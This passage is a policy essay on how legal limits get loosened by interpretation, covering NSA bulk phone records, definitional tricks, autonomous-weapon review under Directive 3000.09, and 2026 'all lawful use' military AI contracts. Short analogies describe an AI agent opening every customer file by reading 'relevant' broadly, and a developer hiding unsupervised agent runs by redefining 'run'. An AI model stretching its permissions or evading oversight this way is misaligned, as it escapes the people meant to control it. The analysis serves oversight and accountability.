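| Those calls, their contacts' calls and the calls of the contacts' contacts | 333,000 | 1,110 |
| All records that might be needed for a search | 1 billion | 1 billion |

Even the generous second reading covers only about one record in 3,000. More importantly, the number of relevant records depends on the investigation under the first two readings, but under the government's reading one suspect justifies collecting as many records as 300 would. The government always has at least one open terrorism investigation, so under its reading the word "relevant" excludes no phone records.

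An AI agent's permissions could widen in the same way. Suppose a company lets an agent open customer files "relevant to its task". An engineer could argue that every file is relevant because the agent cannot know which ones it will need until it has searched them all. The agent could then open every customer file, as if the permission had no relevance requirement.

### The government's defence

The government's best argument is that relevance has long been a broad idea in law. A grand jury can demand a large set of business records although most will be useless, because investigators cannot pick out the useful ones in advance. The Supreme Court also held in 1979 that people have no constitutionally protected expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial.

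The government could also point to limits on what it did with the records. Analysts could search them only by starting from a phone number reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism, so nobody looked at most of them. More than a dozen judges of the surveillance court approved the programme, renewing it over 30 times by the summer of 2013. Congress extended Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, after the administration prepared classified briefing papers for its members. The programme received much more outside review than Yoo's opinion did.

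But the judges heard only from the government, and the court published no full legal justification until September 2013, after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the programme. They also relied on the NSA's account of its own compliance, which was wrong for years. In 2009 the agency admitted that it had been checking each day's incoming records against a list of almost 18,000 phone numbers, only about a tenth of which met the standard of suspicion. It said its staff had thought the standard applied only to "archived" data. Judge Reggie Walton replied that the NSA itself decided when to archive data, so this interpretation made compliance "merely optional".

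The safeguards for searches therefore depended on the same agency that wanted to search. The Justice Department took until March 2013 to adopt the final privacy procedures for Section 215 that Congress had required in 2006, according to a report by its inspector general quoted in Common Dreams (2015).

### What outside reviewers found

The inspectors general who reviewed Stellar Wind in 2009 examined how the government had approved it, but did not rule on whether it was lawful. The Justice Department's inspector general called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on a single lawyer, and found that the lack of review had contributed to an analysis that was at least factually flawed. He also concluded that the government should have moved Stellar Wind to the surveillance court sooner, since the programme was becoming permanent.

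Officials and investigators disagreed about how useful the programme was. Hayden thought it would almost certainly have identified two of the September 11 hijackers if it had existed earlier. FBI agents valued it as one tool among many, although most of its leads had no connection to terrorism. The inspector general concluded that it "generally played a limited role" in the FBI's work against terrorism. His counterpart at the CIA could not judge its effectiveness because the agency had not tracked what the information achieved.

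In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, found by three votes to two that Section 215 did not authorise the phone records programme. The majority objected that the records had no connection to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and that the government's definition of "relevant" was circular and had no limit. They also said the statute allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records. The two dissenters considered the government's interpretation reasonable.

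The Board also found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the United States. In seven years, the records had arguably helped identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. This weakens the argument for relevance, which depended on the assumption that investigators needed the complete collection. Defenders of the collection could reply that a rarely used tool might still be valuable in an emergency, or that the records can help rule out a domestic link to a foreign plot.

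In May 2015 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reached the same conclusion about the statute. The American Civil Liberties Union had standing to sue because one of the documents Snowden leaked was an order covering its phone company. The judges accepted that grand juries can demand records broadly, but noted that the facts and period of a particular investigation limit those demands. They warned that the government's argument would apply equally well to everyone's financial records, medical records and emails. They also refused to treat Congress's renewals of the statute as approval of the secret interpretation, because the public and many legislators could not have known about it.

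The court did not decide whether the programme violated the Constitution, and it let collection continue while Congress debated what to do. In June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which requires a narrower search term. Later that month a surveillance court judge declined to follow the Second Circuit and allowed bulk collection to resume for a transition period. That period ended in November, after the government had used its interpretation for nine years.

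### True statements with unusual definitions

A special definition can also hide what an authorisation permits. Before March 2004, the government held that the NSA "acquired" internet metadata only when an analyst selected a particular record, not when the agency copied and stored it. This mattered, Shorrock explains in *New documents out on Stellarwind*, because the President's authorisations allowed the agency to acquire metadata only if one end of a communication was foreign or the message had a link to terrorism, yet the NSA was gathering purely domestic metadata in bulk. After the Justice Department pointed out the gap, the President declared that such gathering was permissible if analysts looked only at records linked to terrorism, and that he had authorised it all along.

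The Pentagon's intelligence rules similarly defined electronic data as "collected" only once it was in intelligible form. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." After the Snowden leaks, he said that collecting, to him, meant taking a book off the shelf and reading it. He later apologised for a "clearly erroneous" answer and said he had been thinking of a different programme, so it is unclear whether he had the special definition in mind when he answered or used it later as an excuse.

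The word "target" has caused less dispute but is just as easy to misunderstand. A 2008 amendment to FISA lets the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. If the NSA targets a man in Karachi and he calls his sister in Chicago, it can record both of them, although only he is the target. An official can therefore truthfully say that the NSA does not target Americans under this law, and many listeners will wrongly conclude that it does not record their calls.

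Gonzales told the Senate in 2006 that there had been no serious disagreement about the programme the President had confirmed. He was relying on an unusually narrow meaning of "program", which covered only the interception of content that the President had publicly confirmed. The March 2004 confrontation had mainly concerned metadata. The Justice Department's inspector general found that Gonzales had not intended to mislead Congress, but that his testimony had that effect.

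An AI developer could mislead people in the same way. If its lawyer decides that every restart begins a new run, the company can tell customers and regulators that none of its agents has ever run unsupervised for more than 24 hours. The statement would be true by the company's definition, even if an agent had been working unsupervised for a month.

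## Weapons reviews and the "human judgment" rule for autonomous weapons

OLC wrote its interrogation and surveillance opinions in secret for particular programmes, but military lawyers also interpret limits routinely, when they review new weapons their government wants. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

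Reviewers usually start by checking whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one does for chemical weapons. If none does, they consider whether the weapon is of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They assess its normal, expected use, because soldiers can misuse any weapon. They use the developer's specifications, firing trials and medical data on wounds as evidence. Reviewers can approve a weapon with restrictions, such as a ban on firing it into towns.

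More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but only about 20 are known to review weapons systematically. Others may do so privately, since the protocol does not require states to publish their reviews. Governments rarely publish them, because a review can reveal a weapon's range and weaknesses and because they treat it as confidential legal advice. Outsiders therefore seldom learn how reviewers interpreted a rule or whether they ever rejected a weapon.

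The United States has not ratified the protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy, which dates from 1974. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) makes the military departments and agencies that acquire autonomous weapons responsible for ensuring their legal review, so the organisation that wants a weapon also arranges its review.

### Bullets that expand

In 1899, a peace conference in The Hague adopted a declaration against bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body". The declaration gave as examples bullets whose hard jacket does not entirely cover the core or has cuts in it. The delegates had in mind the British "dum-dum" bullet, which spread on impact and tore a large wound. The American delegate, Captain William Crozier, wanted a general ban on bullets that wound more cruelly than necessary to put a soldier out of action. He argued that if the conference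 banned one kind of construction, designers would get the same result from another. The conference preferred the more specific text, and the United States never joined the declaration.

Army snipers later wanted a match bullet, made for target shooting, with a tiny opening at the tip. Its jacket does not fully cover the core, so it resembles one of the declaration's examples. W. Hays Parks, a civilian lawyer for the Army's Judge Advocate General, found it lawful in opinions from 1985 and 1990. He explained that the opening was a by-product of forming the jacket from base to nose, which makes the bullet more accurate at long range. The bullet sometimes broke up in the body, but Parks noted that some ordinary military bullets were more likely to do so, and that this one was neither designed to break up nor used for that reason.

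Parks also relied on the wording of a rule in the 1907 Hague Regulations. American officials had said they would follow the 1899 declaration as far as this was consistent with that rule's purpose. The English translation of the rule forbids weapons "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering", which suggests that the designer's intent matters. But the authoritative French text uses *propres à causer*, meaning "apt to cause", which suggests that the weapon's effects matter.

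The argument for Parks's conclusion is strong even without the English translation. The declaration's main clause covers bullets that expand easily, and the examples only illustrate it, so the clause does not cover a bullet that resembles an example but does not expand easily. Accurate bullets also reduce the danger to bystanders. Parks openly discussed the inconvenient evidence about fragmentation, whereas the interrogation memos left out contrary legal authority.

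The Pentagon later adopted a much broader position. Its 2015 *Law of War Manual* concluded that expanding bullets are unlawful only if they are calculated to cause superfluous injury, and the Army went on to buy a hollow-point round for its new pistol. Supporters point out that police use such bullets because they are less likely to pass through a suspect and hit someone else. But Parks had argued that the sniper bullet did not expand easily, and under the manual's test even a bullet that does can be lawful.

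### Lasers that blind

The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons bans lasers "specifically designed, as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", to cause permanent blindness. The phrase "one of their combat functions" prevents a developer from escaping the ban by giving a blinding weapon a second use.

The protocol protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses, and it excludes blindness that is an incidental effect of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment. Suppose an army builds a laser to destroy tank sights, and it blinds a gunner who is looking through a magnifying sight. The ban does not cover the laser if its designers intended only to destroy the sight, even if they knew that some gunners would go blind. The army must still take all feasible precautions against permanently blinding people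 whose vision is unenhanced.

This interpretation is clearly correct, because the negotiators wrote the exclusion into the treaty. Governments would probably have rejected a ban on every laser that could blind someone, since it would have covered many of the lasers that armies use to measure distances and guide bombs. Without the narrower ban, soldiers would have had weaker protection, because the US Army had concluded in a 1988 opinion that even lasers intended to blind soldiers did not cause unnecessary suffering.

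### Purpose and effect

A test of purpose depends on what the designers or users wanted a weapon to do, and a test of effect depends on what it does. Evidence of purpose is mostly in design documents, contracts and training manuals, which the developer controls, so a developer that knows the test can leave the forbidden purpose out of them. Anyone who obtains the weapon can test its effects, although people may still disagree about how easily a bullet must expand to break the rule.

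Effect tests can also prohibit useful things. A rule against any laser capable of blinding a person would cover range finders, and a rule against any bullet that sometimes fragments would cover much standard ammunition. Purpose tests avoid this by allowing side effects, but they also allow those that the designers expected and perhaps welcomed. OLC used the same distinction between intended and expected effects when it read the torture statute's intent requirement narrowly. The laser protocol's drafters chose a purpose test openly, whereas OLC adopted an unusually demanding one in a secret opinion.

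### Which version of Directive 3000.09 is in force

Directive 3000.09 is the main American policy on autonomous weapons, and some AI companies' military contracts refer to it. It sets rules for design, testing and training, and requires senior officials to approve some weapons. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

The department issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. A March 2026 copy of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* still listed January 2023 as the latest update. The White House then ordered a new version within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest outsiders can read. The order also called for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, so some of the current policy may be secret.

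CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the order puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Annual revision could reduce the need for strained readings, because the department could openly change words that no longer suit it. Annual revision could also weaken the directive quickly. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update and asked how the department would mitigate them if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment.

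According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's draft defence bill would require that relevant systems be "designed and employed" so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A House committee's draft would order the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This could cover software that draws up target lists but does not fire weapons. CSIS similarly argues for treating the software that links sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system in its own right.

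### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that weapons be "designed to allow" appropriate levels of human judgement. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) had almost identical wording. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for missing an opportunity to clarify the wording.

A strict reader would expect a person to look at each target before the weapon fires, while a permissive reader would be satisfied if a commander decided where to send the weapon, for how long and against what kind of target. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government took the permissive reading. It called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that human judgement requires broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

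The permissive reading has a practical justification. If 20 missiles approach a ship within a minute, its crew has an average of three seconds for each. Requiring a person to approve every interception could get the crew killed, although a person should still decide when to switch the system on. But a standard that depends on circumstances can also require less judgement as weapons become faster. An army could buy faster drones and then argue that their speed makes individual approval impracticable.

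The words "designed to allow" also limit the requirement. A weapon with a screen showing each target and a button to cancel the attack allows judgement even if its operator never looks at the screen. Other clauses partly fill this gap. Users must operate the weapon "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, and the military must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement. The Senate draft's word "employed" would address actual use more directly.

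Other governments' phrases are not obviously more exact. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" for Britain and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO. In September 2025, 42 states jointly endorsed "meaningful human control". "Control" suggests a closer connection to the weapon than "judgment" does, but lawyers could disagree about "meaningful" as easily as about "appropriate".

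### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon is one that "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The first definition depends on what the weapon can do, while the second depends on what it is intended to do.

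A single weapon can meet the directive's definitions of both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous weapon. Suppose a missile can find its own targets, but the training manual tells crews to launch it only at a ship they have already chosen. The missile "can" select targets but "is intended" not to. The directive goes by intended use, exempting semi-autonomous weapons from senior review unless they have a mode in which they "are intended to function" autonomously. According to Tan, the military already fields some weapons as semi-autonomous on the basis of doctrine alone, even though they could act autonomously.

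One reason for this choice is that many homing missiles look for a target after launch, so an effect test could reclassify weapons that armies have used for decades. The directive counts such missiles as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the targets the operator chose. Whether a human chose the target therefore depends partly on whether crews follow those procedures.

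The drafters closed one obvious loophole by defining a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and not a general class or type, such as one model of tank. Without this definition, an operator could "select" every enemy tank in a country and call the weapon semi-autonomous.

### Senior review and how a weapon can avoid it

An autonomous weapon that is not exempt needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding. They verify, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate human judgment, that it ends an attack or requests further input if it cannot stay within the intended time and area,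 and that a legal review has taken place. The department's general counsel coordinates on the review.

Lawfare welcomed the 2023 revision for making it clearer which systems need extra scrutiny. Breaking Defense reported that the revision added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the process, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

The exemptions cover four groups:

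- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against sudden or massed attacks by materiel targets
- supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels against materiel targets
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel targets.

Exempt weapons still need legal review and must still satisfy the human judgement requirement. But some exemptions leave room for argument. The directive takes its definition of "materiel" from the Pentagon's dictionary, where it broadly means military equipment. That includes a patrol boat, even though an attack on one can kill its crew. The exemption for defending unmanned vessels is also harder to justify than the one for crewed ships, because no sailor's life depends on a fast reaction. If an armed drone boat sails close to an enemy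 coast and fires on the boats that come out to meet it, the navy could describe the operation as defence.

The organisation acquiring a weapon itself makes the first decision about whether an exemption applies. Pentagon acquisition rules are supposed to require the organisation to document that decision, but the directive does not require that record to be published. The working group of officials and lawyers advises on whether a weapon needs review "when requested". Asked about the reviews after the 2023 update, a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on "any particular weapon system".

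#### The waiver for urgent need

The deputy secretary of defence can waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of the officials who conduct the review. The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for waivers. A waiver removes only the senior review, so the separate legal review and the basic human judgement requirement still apply.

Congress has added some outside scrutiny. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* records an enacted provision on notifying legislators of waivers under the directive, which also includes provisions on legal reviews. Legislators can learn from a notification that officials considered a need urgent, but the notification does not stop the weapon from entering service.

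The department's current plans could make many needs look urgent. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials want a new command for drones and other unmanned weapons to begin operating by October 1, 2027. According to their memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the legislation they want. The memo does not propose waiving any reviews, but a lawyer or official who delays a weapon may now delay the whole department's schedule, and the lawyers will remember that Hegseth dismissed their most senior uniformed colleagues in 2025.

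### A drone sent to an area

Suppose an operator sees eight enemy tanks on a video feed. She draws a square around them on a map, two kilometres on each side, and launches ten drones that may search it for an hour and attack any tank they find. She does not approve the individual strikes.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a similar real attack, in which ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut about two years earlier. People selected the area, and AI identified the targets within it. The drones' maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". The American directive does not govern Ukrainian forces, but the classification of such a weapon under its definitions would depend on how a lawyer described the operator's choice.

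| What the lawyer concludes | Senior review needed? | Fit with the text |
|---|---|---|
| The operator chose a place, and the software chose the tanks | Yes | Good, since the drones select targets without her |
| She chose the eight tanks, and the square only helps the drones find them | No | Good, if those tanks stay there and no others arrive |
| She chose "all enemy tanks in the square" | No | Poor, because this is a class of target limited by place |
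| The manual allows launches only at tanks the operator has chosen, so the drone is semi-autonomous | No | Good for the manual, but not for this launch |

The second conclusion is the most tempting because it is partly true. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can cross the square in four minutes. The eight tanks could leave soon after launch, and for the rest of the hour the drones might attack tanks that the operator had never seen. A careful lawyer could accept the conclusion for a two-minute search but reject it for an hour-long one. An organisation that wanted to avoid review could show the lawyer the two-minute case and leave the time limit adjustable.

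The fourth conclusion shows what can happen when a weapon's classification depends on its intended use. It is hard to argue that nobody intended the drone to work autonomously if the manufacturer built a mode for searching an area, but easier if operators can get the same behaviour by changing a few settings. Under the directive, commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. Using the drone to search an area without that approval would be a clear breach, but officials outside the unit might not hear of it.

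Senior review might not stop the drone either. The reviewers could reasonably decide that choosing the square, the hour and the type of target was an appropriate level of judgement in an empty desert. The same choices would be much harder to defend near a town, where the software might mistake a tractor for a tank. If the army avoided review, it would not have to explain to senior officials where it planned to use the drone.

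### Software that changes after approval

A legal review works well for a bullet because the millionth one behaves much like the first. An autonomous weapon may receive new software every few weeks, and the directive encourages this by requiring tests to show that the weapon's algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Frequent updates are sensible because the enemy will change its camouflage and engineers need to correct mistakes, but they also mean that a weapon could soon be running software its reviewers never examined.

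The directive requires further testing after changes to a weapon, to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features. A modified weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, so that it falls outside the scope of the approval. Deciding whether a difference is substantial requires judgment, and the organisation that owns the weapon usually makes that judgment first.

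Small changes can add up. Suppose engineers update the drone's recognition software every two weeks, and each update changes its decision on 1% of the images in a fixed test set. No single update looks substantial, but after 26 updates in a year, the software could disagree with the approved version on as many as 26% of the images. The directive's wording covers this because it compares the modified weapon with the one officials approved, not with the previous version. To make that comparison, someone has to keep the approved software and run both versions on the same tests.

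A single review can still determine whether a particular version distinguished tanks from civilian vehicles in the conditions of the trial, and whether a separate device reliably stops the drone from leaving its square. The finding about the separate device may remain valid through many updates if the recognition software cannot alter the device. But the recognition result applies only to the tested version in similar conditions. Even if the software never changes, it may work in a desert and fail in snow, so the directive also requires the owner to monitor whether changes in the operating environment call for more tests.

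## Military AI contracts that permit "all lawful" uses

Directive 3000.09 binds the Pentagon's own personnel, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. A company that sells the Pentagon an AI model can add its own limits to the contract. In 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers disputed whether such limits may forbid lawful uses.

### The dispute and the lawsuits

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

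On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (R Street Institute, *Tech leader*). Defense One (2026) explained that the military's use of AI would then have to meet only the legal standard for force in general, not a higher one for machines.

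On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept a contract term permitting "all lawful" uses. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label no American company had received before. That same day OpenAI signed an agreement to put its models on the military's classified networks. Google and xAI also made deals for those networks.

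Hegseth made the designation formal on March 3, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The military kept using Claude after the order. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report from March that US Central Command had used it in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. The 180 days ended on September 2, but *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the migration as still under way on September 11.

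Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. The judge concluded that the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising its views on AI (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

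On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing functions that the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized and necessary". Part of the danger he described was that a supplier might act on its own view of what the contract allowed instead of the Pentagon's.

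Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing. The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so the September ruling stands.

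The lawsuits concern the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier. They do not settle which uses of AI are lawful, so they leave open what an "any lawful use" clause permits.

### What OpenAI announced and what the contract provides

OpenAI announced that its agreement protected three "red lines", two of which matched the limits Anthropic had refused to drop. It published some of the clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The clauses first allow the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", then set limits that are narrower than the red lines.

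| Red line | Published clause | What the clause may still allow |
|---|---|---|
| No directing autonomous weapons | The system will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control" | Directing weapons for which no rule requires human control |
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" listed laws | Monitoring that has some constraint and complies with those laws |
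| No high-stakes automated decisions | No decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same rules | Decisions for which no rule requires a person's approval |

These are extracts, and other parts of the contract may be stricter. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon would release the full contract when The Intercept (2026) asked for its wording in March.

### A weapons ban that depends on Pentagon policy

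The weapons ban applies only where some rule "requires human control", which may be rare. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the US government has distinguished from manual control. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that no policy requires human control of a drone that searches an area for tanks, so an OpenAI model may direct it.

OpenAI could reply that the parties used "human control" to mean what the directive requires, since the clause would otherwise have almost no effect. That argument is sensible, because courts usually avoid readings that leave a clause with no effect. But it would only return the dispute to the word "appropriate", which the Pentagon interprets.

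The word "independently" also narrows the ban. If a model picks 40 targets and an officer approves the whole list with one click, the Pentagon could say the model did not direct anything independently.

#### If the policy changes

Suppose that when OpenAI and the Pentagon signed the contract, Pentagon policy required a person to approve every strike in a town. The contract would then forbid an OpenAI model from choosing and attacking targets there by itself. Six months later, the Pentagon changes the policy to require a commander's approval only for the area and hour of the attack. If the contract refers to whatever policy is in force at the time, it no longer forbids those strikes, even though its wording is the same and the Pentagon did not need OpenAI's consent to change the policy.

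The policy in this example is invented, but the White House did order an update to Directive 3000.09 just over three months after OpenAI signed its contract.

#### Whether the contract fixes a date

OpenAI denies that later changes in law or policy could loosen the limit. It wrote that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", and that use of its models must stay within those standards even if the government changes them.

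The published clauses don't clearly support this. They give a date for only one text, the January 25, 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" and the opening permission refers to "applicable law", both without a date.

*All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous non-lawyers who consulted an expert in national security law, examines the problem in detail. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships said the company had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, pointed to the "date stamps". But Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, was confident that the published language does not limit the contract to the law as it stood then. In his view, a contract that names a law normally means the version currently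 in force unless the parties explicitly agree otherwise.

Two arguments support OpenAI's interpretation. Specific clauses generally prevail over general ones, so the sentences about weapons and surveillance might override the broad permission. An unpublished clause might also define "applicable law" as OpenAI does. But if no such clause exists, the single date counts against this interpretation, because it shows that the drafters knew how to specify which version of a rule applies and did not do so in the language on human control.

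Even a fixed date would help less than OpenAI suggests. It would preserve the wording of the 2023 directive, but the Pentagon could still change what level of human judgement it considers "appropriate".

### "Deliberate" surveillance and bought location data

American military and intelligence agencies buy large datasets from commercial brokers, including records of where people's phones have been. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant for some electronic location tracking. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, writes that the executive branch has never published its explanation of how buying such data complies with the Constitution, and that no independent court has ruled on the practice. He thinks these purchases were central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

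The clauses that OpenAI published on February 28 did not mention purchased data. After criticism, the company and the Pentagon agreed on an addendum, which OpenAI published on March 2. The addendum prohibits "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It adds that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the "procurement or use" of commercially acquired personal information.

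The addendum is an improvement because the Pentagon can no longer argue that the parties never considered bought data. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" make the limit depend on the user's purpose. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were Americans, the purchase covered 980,000 Americans. The command could foresee this, yet it could say it was looking for foreigners and obtained the Americans' data incidentally.

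Suppose a military unit gives such a dataset to an OpenAI model and asks which phones have been near a bomb-maker's house abroad, and where those phones spend the night. To answer, the model searches the movements of all 980,000 Americans. The unit knew the model would do this, but watching Americans was not its purpose in buying the data or asking the question, so its lawyer can plausibly say that no "deliberate" surveillance took place.

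The model then reports that 12 of the phones spend the night in Michigan, and an analyst asks for everywhere those phones have been in the past year. This request is much harder to call incidental. The lawyer could fall back on the government's old position, described by Laperruque, that only collecting data counts as surveillance and searching data it already holds does not. But the addendum expressly covers the "use" of bought data and prohibits "tracking", so it probably forbids the analyst's request for the phones' past locations, but not the search of 980,000 Americans that led to it.

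The Pentagon has a practical reason to want a test of purpose. Almost any large commercial dataset includes some Americans' records, so a ban on every search that touches them could prevent the military from using such data even against foreign enemies. Limiting how many Americans' records a search may cover, or what the unit may keep afterwards, would have been another way to address this problem.

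The Pentagon could also argue that the addendum's opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. OpenAI would presumably answer that the parties had no need to mention purchased data if they only meant to repeat the law.

OpenAI also reported that the Pentagon had agreed not to let its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, use the service without a new agreement. Laperruque considers this exclusion meaningful, given the NSA's record of bulk collection, but he asks whether an intelligence agency could get another part of the Pentagon to run a search on its behalf. The exclusion also would not cover Special Operations Command, which bought the prayer app's data but is not an intelligence agency.

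### Whether the government or the supplier should decide

The Pentagon holds that an elected government should decide how to use its lawful powers. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but the public doesn't choose who runs Anthropic. Armies don't ask missile manufacturers which targets they may hit. If every supplier set its own limits, one model might help plan an operation that another refused to assist, and a company might change its terms during a war. The administration accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. Some of the Pentagon's critics share part of this concern. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept she worried about corporations making "determinations in warfare that are ultimately state obligations".

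The argument from respect for elected government is most convincing when Congress has decided the question. For autonomous weapons, Congress has mostly left the decision to the Pentagon, so "lawful" largely means "permitted by Pentagon policy", which appointed officials write. A buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms can go to another supplier, as the Pentagon did, so the argument does not explain why the Pentagon also had to label Anthropic a risk.

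The Pentagon's approach also requires it to supervise its own use of AI. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on government contracting, argues that "any lawful use" terms shift responsibility for managing risk from suppliers to the government while retirements and job cuts are shrinking its purchasing workforce.

Anthropic argues that it should keep its limits because existing law does not address what AI makes possible. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has argued that AI can combine scattered, individually harmless records into a full picture of anyone's life, and that "the law has not yet caught up". Until recently, the labor required limited this kind of surveillance even where the law did not. If an analyst needed ten minutes to review one person's movements, purchases and messages, reviewing a million people would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 analysts working full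 time for a year. Legislators had little reason to prohibit something so impractical, but an agency with enough computers could now have AI models do it in a few days.

Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about weapons. Soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, such as orders to fire on protesters, and leaders have to plan for this. Laws written for human armies could take this check for granted, but it disappears if machines do the shooting. It accepts that some autonomous weapons are appropriate and notes that Anthropic does too.

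Anthropic's limits still have to be interpreted, because "mass" surveillance and "fully" autonomous weapons are matters of degree. A contract that used those words would not change whenever the Pentagon revised a policy, but the two sides could easily disagree about whether a search covering 5,000 people was "mass" surveillance. Anthropic might also never learn what the Pentagon had decided. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's models in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

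### OpenAI's case for technical safeguards

OpenAI argues that the way it deploys its models makes its red lines more enforceable than a supplier's usage policy alone would. It says it runs the models on cloud servers, keeps "full discretion" over the safety systems around them, and has security-cleared engineers and safety researchers involved in the work. A contract is enforced mainly after a breach, when one party finds out and complains, whereas a technical safeguard can stop a forbidden use as it happens. If OpenAI's software blocks the tracking of Americans, a Pentagon lawyer's permissive reading of the contract does not remove the block.

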